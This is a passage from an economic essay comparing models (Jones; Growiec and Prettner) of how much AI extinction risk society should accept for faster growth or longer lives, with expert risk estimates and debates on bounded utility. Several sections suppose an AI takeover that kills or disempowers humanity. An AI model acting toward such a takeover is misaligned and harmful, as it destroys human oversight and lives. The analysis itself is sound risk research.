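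Jones points out that people with different incomes will disagree about such a gamble. If everyone has the same utility function with γ = 2, anyone who consumes more than 1.57 times the average would refuse even the 1 percent risk. Poorer people would want to continue for longer, because they have more to gain from consumption and, by this measure, less to lose.

### A one-time risk

Jones's other model has a single decision. If society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise consumption grows faster for ever. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over time, shrunk at an effective discount rate r of 2 percent a year. Half of that is the death rate, and the other half is impatience less the birth rate. For γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

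W(g) = bound/r − [1/(γ−1)] / [r + (γ−1)g].

With γ = 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption, the ceiling on utility is 7 and the formula for welfare becomes 350 − 1/(0.02 + g), where g is the growth rate of consumption. The first term is the value of living at the ceiling from now on. The second is the shortfall from the ceiling, which shrinks faster when consumption grows faster. Society should adopt AI if the extinction risk δ is less than 1 − W(without AI)/W(with AI), where W is welfare. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

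| Consumption, with γ = 2 | Welfare | Cutoff compared with ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 300 | – |
| Grows 2% a year | 325 | – |
| Grows 10% a year | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Grows 30% a year | 346.9 | 6.3% |
| Infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |

The 7.1 percent for a singularity follows from the share-of-the-bound formula, corrected for ordinary growth. Present utility is 6 out of a possible 7, which leaves one seventh of the bound to gain. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that seventh without AI, after discounting, because 325 is midway between 300 and 350. AI can add only the other half, which is one fourteenth of the bound, or 7.1 percent.

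The next table gives the cutoffs for different values of γ. The cutoffs for 1.01, 2 and 3 are from Jones, and the others come from applying his assumptions to logarithmic utility and to γ = 1.5.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

All these figures assume that AI affects only consumption. They are much higher if it also lengthens lives.

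The correction for ordinary growth matters more when society cares more about the future. AI can add only r/(r + (γ−1)g₀) of the missing share, where r is the effective discount rate and g₀ is growth without AI. If the discount rate falls from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, one of the cases Jones considers, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. A very patient society would get close to the ceiling through ordinary growth, without the risk, so a singularity would only bring the gains forward.

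The cutoff also falls as people become richer. With γ = 2, it is inversely proportional to consumption. A person who consumes half the average would accept a 14 percent risk for a singularity, and a person who consumes twice the average would accept 3.6 percent. After another 50 years of ordinary growth, the average person would accept 2.6 percent.

### Very large but finite gains

Jones finds it unappealing that any risk short of certain death is acceptable when γ is 1 or less, and he notes that a large economics literature focuses on values above 1. The 93.4 percent cutoff at γ = 1.01 is hardly easier to accept. Utility then has a ceiling, but people would need about 10³⁰ times their current consumption to get half of the gain that more consumption could ever bring. With γ = 2, doubling their consumption would be enough.

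Physical limits therefore matter a lot when γ is near 1. Suppose AI immediately and permanently raised consumption to 10,000 times its present level. The cutoff would fall from 100 to 54 percent for logarithmic utility and from 93 to 53 percent for γ = 1.01, but it would remain 7.1 percent for γ = 2.

The duration of rapid growth has a similar effect. If growth were 10 percent a year for 50 years and then returned to 2 percent, the cutoff for logarithmic utility would fall from 36 to 27 percent, while the cutoff for γ = 2 would stay at 4.9 percent. Most of the debate about bottlenecks concerns how fast growth could become and how long it could last. With γ = 2, these can move the cutoff only between zero and about 7 percent, and a few decades of 10 percent growth would raise it most of the way to that maximum. Someone who believes that γ is 1 or less cannot decide what risk to accept without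 settling that debate.

### Where utility is zero

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, and reach far more cautious answers. In their model, AI that takes over society's main decisions either kills everyone at once or brings rapid growth forever. Without a takeover, growth is 1.75 percent a year. The next table shows their cutoffs for immediate extinction at a 3 percent discount rate.

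| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.00055% |
| 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| 40% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.00120% |

The paper's main case assumes γ = 1.5, 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting, which gives a cutoff of 0.28 percent. One passage misprints this as 0.0028 percent, but the table lists the probability as 0.0028, and the closing discussion uses the correct figure.

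Growiec and Prettner's results for logarithmic utility resemble Jones's, but at γ = 2 their cutoff is thousands of times lower than his. Differences in growth and discount rates cannot explain the gap, because combining their rates with Jones's value of life gives a cutoff of 7.8 percent at γ = 2, about 6,800 times theirs.

The difference comes from the level of consumption at which utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner use the shifted utility function introduced earlier, which is zero at C = 1, and also give death a utility of zero. In their model, C = 1 is bare subsistence, where life is no better than death, instead of present consumption as before, and C measures consumption in multiples of subsistence.

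They give no figure for present consumption, but a value of 47,000 reproduces their cutoffs at 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting for all three values of γ. With γ = 2, for example, welfare is

1/0.03 − (1/47,000) / (0.03 + g).

The second term, the shortfall from the ceiling, is 0.00045 with ordinary growth and 0.00006 with 30 percent growth. AI adds 0.00038 to a total of 33.3, a gain of 0.00115 percent. The gain is small because people today already have 99.998 percent of the utility that consumption could ever bring.

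A figure of 47,000 is reasonable for annual consumption in dollars, but not for a multiple of subsistence. If it were both, a person could subsist on one dollar a year. The formula also implies that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or $2.2 billion, with γ = 2, and 432 years of consumption, or about $20 million, with γ = 1.5. Even the lower value is 80 times the figure Jones takes from the evidence.

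The table below keeps growth at 30 percent and the discount rate at 3 percent and changes only the zero point. Brackets show the value of a life-year in years of consumption.

| Present consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 times the zero point | 45% (10.8) | 0.28% (432) | 0.00115% (46,999) |
| 47 times the zero point | 68% (3.9) | 9.1% (12) | 1.15% (46) |
| Set to make a life-year worth 6 | 59% (6) | 16% (6) | 7.8% (6) |

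The middle row would fit subsistence of $1,000 a year and consumption of $47,000. With γ = 2, moving the zero point this far divides the value of a life-year by about 1,000, which multiplies the cutoff by 1,000. With logarithmic utility, the same move subtracts 6.9 years of consumption from the value of a life-year, which raises the cutoff only by about half, from 45 to 68 percent.

Jones's approach also implies, awkwardly, that billions of people are no better off than the dead, an idea most of them would surely reject. With γ = 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption, utility reaches zero at one seventh of present consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that. (The formula is the same as Weitzman's for the floor on consumption, with 6 in place of λ.)

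No CRRA curve with γ = 2 can match both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that poor people value their lives. Jones's calculation for an average American uses only the value of life at present consumption and the further gain up to the ceiling, so the curve's errors below present consumption don't affect it. Growiec and Prettner instead calibrate the curve at subsistence, which puts the error in the value of present life, and the cutoff depends directly on that value. Jones's cutoffs are therefore the better guide for people with roughly American incomes, though they would need a different calibration for the world as a whole.

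Someone could defend a far higher value by arguing that humanity's survival matters more than the sum of what individuals would pay to stay alive. Weitzman's λ for civilisation reflects a similar idea. If each year of humanity's existence were worth 1,000 years of consumption, the share-of-the-bound formula with γ = 2 would give a cutoff of 0.1 percent. Choosing such a high value is a moral judgement about extinction that needs its own argument, because it does not follow from assuming that people are averse to risk.

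Growiec and Prettner also write that a more patient society would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction, which is true for logarithmic utility but not for γ = 1.5. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 34 to 88 percent as the discount rate falls from 5 to 0.2 percent, because the utility gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening. With γ = 1.5, in their table it falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Utility is then bounded, and as in Jones's model, patience makes society less willing to gamble because ordinary growth has time to close most of the gap.

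They also include γ = 0.7, where infinite welfare does not require a singularity. Utility grows at 0.3 times the rate of consumption in the long run, so with 3 percent discounting, permanent growth of 10 percent a year is enough to make welfare infinite. Any risk short of certain extinction is then acceptable. If the discount rate is only 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite even without AI, so the two futures cannot be compared by subtracting the welfare of one from that of the other.

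### One risk for everybody

The estimate that a life-year is worth six years of consumption comes from people's choices about small, separate risks, such as taking a dangerous job. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk much worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. If society counted extinction as twice as great a loss, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1 to 3.7 percent.

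Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for the same kind of caution. Natural selection should favour creatures that are more averse to a risk shared by the whole population than to an equal risk that each member faces separately, because a population can recover from scattered deaths. This may explain why people feel differently about the two risks, but it does not show that they are right to. Extinction would also mean the loss of all future generations, which is a separate reason to consider the shared risk worse.

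They also suggest that humanity as a whole might be less cautious than the average person. A few leaders of AI companies could take the gamble for everyone, and their past success in business suggests that they are unusually willing to take risks. Competition could push them to take even more. On this view, logarithmic utility partly reflects the pressures that favour developing risky AI. These pressures are a reason to expect society to take more risk, but they don't give a planner choosing on everyone's behalf a reason to approve of it.

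### Expert estimates of extinction risk

The cutoffs are useful only when compared with the actual risk, which nobody can measure. In the best-known survey, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

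Kauk asked 241 language models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and they varied much less than the researchers did. This is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk says, the answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys.

A more recent panel of experts, surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Most conceivable catastrophes of that size would leave survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower, perhaps much lower.

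Individual estimates of the risk range from near 0 to near 100 percent. Growiec and Prettner list the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent, a group of superforecasters at 0.38 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95 percent. In March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Such forecasts may be too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will not be alive to lose points. In September, McGreevy (2026) reported a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

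Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair criticism of the figure's apparent precision, since no record of past extinctions could supply a frequency. But a government that allows AI development for the sake of growth is still acting as if the risk is below its cutoff, even if no one has written down a probability.

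The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers is 5 percent, which is below Jones's singularity cutoff for γ = 2 and almost equal to his cutoff for 10 percent growth. The mean is 16.2 percent, more than twice the singularity cutoff. Expected utility is linear in probability, so someone who trusts every researcher equally should use the mean. The most pessimistic answers strongly influence the mean, and people who think those researchers are badly informed can reasonably give their answers less weight.

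At γ = 1.5, the median is well below both cutoffs based on Jones's assumptions, and the mean is just below the singularity cutoff. At γ = 3, even the median is too high. Growiec and Prettner's main cutoff of 0.28 percent is lower than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, so by Growiec and Prettner's calculation, society should refuse AI even if some of the least worried forecasters are right. That conclusion depends on where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point. If a life-year is worth six years of consumption, the cutoff in the same case is 16 percent.

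The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, collected published estimates of the extinction risk, whose median was 25 percent. This is slightly below the roughly 30 percent that Jones's model allows at γ = 2 if AI also halves mortality, and harsimony asks whether a planner would then go ahead. If AI only raises consumption, 25 percent is more than three times the risk the model allows.

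Most surveys also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which might be better or worse than death. The cutoff for any bad outcome is

δ* = (W(with AI) − W(without AI)) / (W(with AI) − W(bad outcome)).

For a singularity with γ = 2, the numerator is 350 − 325 = 25. If disempowered people kept half the welfare they would have at today's consumption, the bad outcome would be worth 150 and the cutoff would be 12.5 percent. If their lives were as much worse than death as present life is better than death, the bad outcome would be worth −300 and the cutoff would be 3.8 percent. A single estimate that combines extinction and disempowerment is therefore hard to compare with any one cutoff.

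Many estimates also include futures in which AI never becomes powerful enough to bring the benefits, so they are lower than the risk that matters here, which is the risk if AI does become that powerful. To illustrate, Growiec and Prettner treat the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the product of a 20 percent chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, a 10 percent chance that it then takes over, and a 19 percent chance that the takeover leads to extinction, either immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner, not the forecasters, chose these three probabilities.

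With those inputs, a society deciding whether to let AI take over would face a 19 percent risk of extinction, well above Jones's 7.1 percent. But if a takeover were 90 percent likely, an overall risk of 0.38 percent would imply a risk of only 0.42 percent if a takeover happened. So two people could agree on the overall probability of extinction and still disagree about whether the benefits of powerful AI were worth the danger.

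## Whether welfare has an upper bound

Low cutoffs, such as Jones's 7 percent at γ = 2, depend on utility having a ceiling and on Americans with average incomes already being close to it. If the ceiling were 100 times present utility, unlimited consumption could justify an extinction risk of 99 percent. An argument that a ceiling exists therefore gives little reason for caution without an estimate of how high it is.

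It also matters what the ceiling applies to. There might be a limit to a person's wellbeing at any moment, to how good a whole life can be, or to how good a world can be. CRRA utility with γ above 1 limits only how good each year is. Suppose nobody can have more than 10 units of wellbeing in a year:

Best life of 80 years = 10 × 80 = 800 units

Best world of N such lives = 800 × N units

The value of the world has no limit unless the number of people, N, has one, and the value of a life that could last forever would have no limit either. The cutoffs that consider only consumption avoid this problem because they rest on the assumption that AI changes neither the number of people nor the length of their lives.

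### The argument from the axioms

Continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, implies that if X is better than Z and Z is better than Y, then some gamble with a chance of X and otherwise Y is worse than Z. Let Z be present life, Y death, and X a gamble with infinite expected utility. Then any gamble with a nonzero chance of X and otherwise death also has infinite expected utility, so it is better than present life, which violates the axiom.

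The economists Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch set out this conflict in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* and respond to it by bounding utility. The axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, another standard foundation for the theory, imply that utility must be bounded. Savage seems not to have noticed this at first. In 1954 he called a bound reasonable but mathematically awkward, and in a footnote to the second edition of his book he acknowledged that his axioms require one.

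Anyone who accepts such axioms for every conceivable gamble must accept a ceiling on utility. But the axioms alone can't support a low cutoff, because a ceiling 10⁵⁰ times present utility satisfies them just as well as one slightly above it.

They apply equally to infinite losses, so utility needs a floor as well as a ceiling, which no CRRA function provides. Relative risk aversion must not stay above 1 as consumption approaches zero, or utility falls without limit, and it must not stay below 1 as consumption grows, or utility rises without limit. The natural solution is for risk aversion to increase with consumption, as Arrow had suggested in 1965. A simple function with this property is

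U(C) = C / (C + k),

whose relative risk aversion, 2C/(C + k), rises from 0 towards 2. Setting k at 0.2 makes a life-year worth six years of consumption at the present level, where risk aversion is 1.67 and utility is five sixths of its ceiling.

This curve also fixes a flaw in Jones's calibration, which, with γ = 2, gives a person who consumes one seventh as much as the average American the same utility as being dead. On this curve, that person has half the average American's utility. The remaining room for improvement is similar, at one sixth of maximum utility on this curve and one seventh on Jones's, so the fix makes little difference to the value of gambling on AI.

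It is less clear whether people's risk aversion rises with wealth. Arrow and Priebsch cite, among other studies, a paper by Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella titled *Relative risk aversion is constant*. But on this curve, doubling consumption from its present level would raise risk aversion only from 1.67 to 1.82, and household data could easily miss a change that small.

### What people's choices reveal about γ

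Estimates of γ above 1 are the main reason for thinking that the ceiling is low, but different kinds of behaviour give different estimates. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk on economic growth, Trammell points out that people act as if γ were high when they choose between investments, but low when they decide how much to save. Many hold bonds although shares have paid far more on average. Yet people also save for modest returns even though they expect to be richer later, when a high γ would make extra money worth little to them. The standard formula uses a single γ for both decisions.

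Even a precise estimate would describe only the incomes at which people made their choices. Consider a curve with γ = 2 up to ten times present consumption and γ = 1 beyond that. Nobody choosing among outcomes below the join would behave any differently from a person with γ = 2 throughout, but the spliced curve has no ceiling. Above the join, and with present utility set at zero, it is

U(C) = 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(C/10).

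At a million times present consumption, this gives a gain of 2.05 units, compared with 1.00 on the ordinary curve. The difference is modest. The gain would reach 6 units, the value of present life in Jones's calibration, only if consumption rose about 10²³-fold. Whether utility has an upper bound therefore matters less than how fast it rises over the levels of consumption people could reach.

Accepting any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth seems absurd, and many people take this as evidence of an upper bound on welfare. With γ = 0.5 and a life-year worth six years of consumption, a 99 percent risk of extinction is worth taking in the model once survivors would be about 89,000 times richer. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), they would have to be 10²⁵⁸ times richer, which no physical economy could achieve. The absurdity is therefore good evidence against values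 of γ well below 1, but much weaker evidence against logarithmic utility, which justifies reckless gambles only for amounts of wealth that nobody could have.

Intuitions about enormous wealth also depend on what people imagine buying with it. People who picture more of the same familiar things may be right that the gains would soon run out, but still misjudge what AI could offer.

### New goods

Trammell illustrates this with an imaginary society, named after the medieval Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as the number of horses grows. But a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Trammell concludes that no single quantity called consumption determines utility in both societies. Similarly, the banker Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich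 but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

In Trammell's model, people divide their consumption C equally among a range of goods, L, and the utility from each good has its own ceiling. For γ = 2 and enough consumption to make every good worth buying, total utility is

U = L × (1 − L/C).

| Consumption (C) | Range of goods (L) | Utility | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
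| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Consuming ten times as much of the same goods raises utility by 10 percent, while doubling the range of goods raises it by nearly 80 percent, even if total consumption stays the same. If C and L keep growing together, utility has no limit.

Only goods that offer something different count towards L. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not, because two ordinary loaves would do as well. The model also assumes that each new good adds as much as the last. If successive goods instead had ceilings of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, total utility could never exceed 2. With ceilings of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, it would have no limit but would grow very slowly. Later goods probably do add somewhat less, because a day has only 24 hours and new pleasures partly displace old ones. Medicines are a partial exception, since a cure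 takes up little of anyone's time.

The model could explain why saving and investment give different estimates of γ. In the standard formula, the interest rate equals impatience plus γ times the growth rate of consumption. If interest is 3 percent, impatience is 1 percent and growth is 2 percent, γ is 1. But if the range of goods grows by 1 percent a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1 percent, and the same formula gives a γ of 2. People would then save as if utility were logarithmic because they expect better things to buy, even though the utility of today's goods has a ceiling. Trammell mentions other explanations, such as acquiring expensive habits or wanting to keep up with richer neighbours, and these would not raise the ceiling.

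*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes a later model in which an endless series of goods become free one after another. Each good can add at most 1 to utility, and one more becomes free in each unit of time, so utility at time t is t + ½ and rises for ever. Measured consumption growth stays constant. It could be much faster in a world that only made more of its existing goods, but utility there would stop at a ceiling. On this view, forecasts of economic growth are a poor guide to how much AI could improve lives. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell guesses that the utility of today's goods has a ceiling, that future goods could raise it, and that new goods have done so many times before.

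In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) look for such a rise in American data. The value of a statistical life is lifetime utility divided by the marginal utility of consumption, so lifetime utility grows at the growth rate of that value plus the growth rate of marginal utility. If people save optimally, marginal utility grows at the rate of impatience minus the interest rate. In their main calculation for 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life grew by 6.0 percent a year, the rate of impatience was 1 percent and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly sevenfold in total. A second way of estimating the value of life gives a fivefold rise. With a fixed utility curve, consumption growth would have only roughly doubled lifetime utility, and Trammell and Jones suggest that the difference arose because new and better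 goods raised the upper bound on utility.

This is weak evidence. The result depends heavily on the interest rate. With a rate 4 percentage points above that on Treasury bills, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main calculation, all of the growth comes before 1980. Lifetime utility then falls by 0.5 percent a year through the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and many new medicines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new goods steadily raise the ceiling. The size of the gap also depends on the fixed curve chosen for comparison. If γ = 2, a life-year is worth six years of consumption today and growth has been 2 percent since 1940, yearly utility has risen 3.7-fold with no change in the ceiling. Longer lives would account for part of the remaining difference.

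### More people

Total welfare can also grow through the number of lives. Jones extends his model of a yearly extinction risk to let AI increase the population. If the population grows at rate n while the AI runs, and society counts everyone's welfare equally, the condition for continuing becomes

(h − n) × V(C) < g,

where h is the yearly risk, V(C) the value of a life-year and g the growth of consumption. An extra percentage point of population growth cancels a percentage point of yearly risk. If n is at least as large as h, society should never stop, whatever the value of γ, because the expected number of people never falls. A ceiling on each person's utility does nothing to prevent this.

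The conclusion follows only if creating a new person makes up for losing an existing one, which the person-affecting view denies. Anyone who accepts that premise also has to consider digital minds. If some AI systems could have lives worth living, and their lives counted, the population could grow as fast as people could build computers. Physical resources would still limit its size, but the limit could be far above any plausible human population.

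*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) gives conditions under which society can coherently maximise expected total utility. Each person's utility must have a ceiling and a floor, and the expected number of people who ever live must be finite. With 130 million births a year and a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the expected number of future people is 130 billion. If births also grew by 0.1 percent a year, the expected number would be infinite. These conditions keep expected total utility finite, but they do not cap the total itself. Even a very small chance of a large enough population could still outweigh any fixed benefit.

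A planner could impose a ceiling on the world's value directly, by giving additional welfare less weight as the total rises. But that planner could then choose an option that is worse for everybody in expectation. Suppose the planner can give 100 people a guaranteed 0.49 units of welfare each, or toss a single coin that gives all of them 1 unit or all of them nothing. The toss gives each person 0.5 units in expectation. A planner who values total welfare W at W/(W + 100) values the toss at 0.25 and the guarantee at 0.33, and so picks the guarantee.

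### Recklessness and timidity

Deciding whether to accept a ceiling on welfare partly means choosing between unattractive consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

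Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three properties:

- **Recklessness:** for any guaranteed benefit, however good, and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the small chance of it better.
- **Timidity:** there are cases in which no increase in a prize, however large, could make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
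- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Intransitivity is largely left aside. A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless if value has no ceiling and timid if it has one. Without a ceiling, for any probability p, however small, some prize is worth more than 1/p times the guaranteed benefit, so a chance p of that prize is better than the guarantee. With a ceiling, a prize already close to it can hardly get better, so a larger prize may not make up for even a small loss of probability.

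Timidity has odd results for a single life. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring a person very close to the upper bound on welfare. One coin toss offers 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person could choose the first toss, giving up an even chance of a happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long to avoid an equal chance of one more second of misery.

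Another problem with a ceiling on the value of a world is that everything in the world affects how close it is to the ceiling. If distant galaxies once contained enough flourishing life, the world would already be near its ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence on remote places and times strange. The objection does not apply to a ceiling on the value of each person's life, because nothing in another galaxy brings anyone on Earth closer to their own ceiling. It is therefore a reason to apply the ceiling to lives rather than worlds, but total welfare then has no limit if the number of lives has none.

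Recklessness has problems too. Even without assuming expected utility, Beckstead and Thomas can construct a version of the St Petersburg game that is better than any of its possible prizes, so a player would trade whatever they won for another play. A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite benefit. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that has reached the end of technological progress and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but if it were reckless it would probably use nearly all its resources to look for the infinite benefit instead, and continue as long as the chance of success stayed above zero.

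*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to the paradox, rejects the demand to choose between these options. It argues that decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That is a fair response to a prize of 10^50,000 years, but it helps less with AI, where estimates of the probability of extinction are disputed but often several percent, and a government still has to decide what to do.

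These larger probabilities also limit what we can learn about AI from the paradox, because a person can reject recklessness and still accept a great deal of risk. Someone with a ceiling of ten times their present utility would refuse the devil's later swaps, and so would not be reckless, but would accept an extinction risk of nearly 90 percent for an outcome close to that ceiling.

### Limits to how bad things can be

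Beckstead and Thomas's argument applies to harms too. If there is a limit to how bad a world can be, then once a catastrophe is severe enough, further suffering adds almost nothing to its badness. Suppose a planner measures the harm of n people living in permanent misery as n/(n + 1 million). The planner would prefer a 10 percent chance that a trillion people suffer this way to a 10.1 percent chance that a billion do.

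Beckstead and Thomas find a floor on harms even less plausible than a ceiling on benefits, because extra years of misery do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But having no floor is reckless, because a society without one would accept certain misery for a great many people to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of misery for sufficiently many more.

Someone who thinks benefits have an upper limit but harms do not must accept that a tiny probability of vast enough suffering would outweigh every benefit of AI. This is a reason to refuse AI only if AI makes such suffering more likely. If such suffering were more likely without AI, the same view would favour developing AI.

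Extinction is valued at zero, so it needs no separate lower bound. An upper bound on the value of a world limits both the loss from extinction and the gain from AI, and removing that bound increases how large both can be.

### Being unsure about the bound

None of these arguments is decisive, so a reasonable person might give some credence to both bounded and unbounded theories. A popular proposal is to treat this like any other uncertainty and average the theories' utilities, weighting each by the theory's probability. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident that γ is 2 and 1 percent confident that it is 0.5. Both theories value a year of life at six years of present consumption.

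| Consumption (present = 1) | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 0.5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 204 | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.0 | 2,004 | 27 |
| 100,000,000 | 7.0 | 20,004 | 207 |

In the last row, nearly all of the average comes from the theory the person thinks is almost certainly false. The highest extinction risk the person would accept rather than stay at present consumption rises from 14 percent under γ = 2 alone to 97 percent.

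Beckstead and Thomas show that this does not depend on the particular numbers. They assume that the person and each theory rank gambles by expected utility, and that the person follows the theories whenever they agree. If every theory ranks one option at least as high as another, and some theory ranks it higher, the person must prefer it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight above zero. Unless another term cancels it, a single term with no limit leaves the whole sum with no limit, so any credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless.

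The weights still affect how large a benefit has to be before the unbounded theory dominates, and there is no accepted method for comparing units of utility across theories. The table scales the two theories to give the same value to life and to a little extra money today, which is a natural choice but not the only one. Dividing the weight on γ = 0.5 by 100 would make the level of consumption at which that theory dominates about 10,000 times higher.

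Averaging across theories also affects the lower tail. A person with some credence in a theory that puts no limit on how bad suffering can be would give enormous weight to the worst outcomes. If they also had a little credence in unlimited benefits, they could again be subtracting one infinity from another, even if they think both limits probably exist.

Some philosophers reject the averaging. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend following whichever theory one finds most probable, so that a theory with 1 percent credence can't determine the whole result. But the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. A person with 40 percent credence in γ = 0.5, 30 percent in γ = 2 and 30 percent in γ = 3 would act as if utility had no ceiling, despite being 60 percent sure that it does. Others, such as Brian Weatherson, might deny that there are any interesting rules for acting under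 moral uncertainty, which avoids the problem but gives an undecided government no guidance.

Part of the uncertainty is about facts, and the case for averaging is much stronger for that part. It includes whether AI would bring new kinds of goods, how much each would add to people's lives, and how far consumption could grow. Physical limits constrain the possible answers, and within those limits an unbounded theory need not dominate the average. If the person in the table gave the 1 percent to logarithmic utility instead of γ = 0.5, the weighted average at 100 million times present consumption would be 7.2, barely above the 7.0 that γ = 2 gives alone.

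## Longer lives as the main benefit

If the utility of consumption has a ceiling, people can gain only a limited amount from getting richer, but they can still gain from living longer. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption could raise that only to 7. One more year of life at today's consumption adds another 6. Jones describes cures and extinction as "in the same units" because cures add years of life and extinction takes them away.

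Suppose AI leaves consumption unchanged, raises remaining life expectancy from L₀ to L₁ years, and kills everyone at once with probability δ. If each year has utility u and future years count in full, developing AI is better when

(1 − δ) × u × L₁ > u × L₀.

The utility of a year cancels, so the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − L₀/L₁.

Doubling life expectancy therefore justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. This cutoff does not depend on γ or the value of a life-year, which determined the cutoffs for consumption.

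Yearly risks work the same way. If a person's own death rate is m and the extinction hazard is h, the chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(m+h)T), which depends only on their sum. An AI that raised the yearly extinction risk by 0.3 percentage points but lowered each person's own death rate by 0.5 points would make every individual safer.

### Halving the death rate

In Jones's model of a one-time risk, people die at a constant rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes that a successful AI halves the rate to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the extinction-risk cutoffs. The column for halved mortality alone applies his formula with growth kept at 2 percent, and the other columns are his own results.

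| γ | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Singularity and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For γ of 2 or 3, nearly all of the combined cutoff comes from longer lives. Halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy later years. A constant stream of utility u is worth u/r at discount rate r, so welfare without AI is 75 percent (0.015/0.020) of welfare with it. Longer lives alone therefore give a cutoff of 25 percent.

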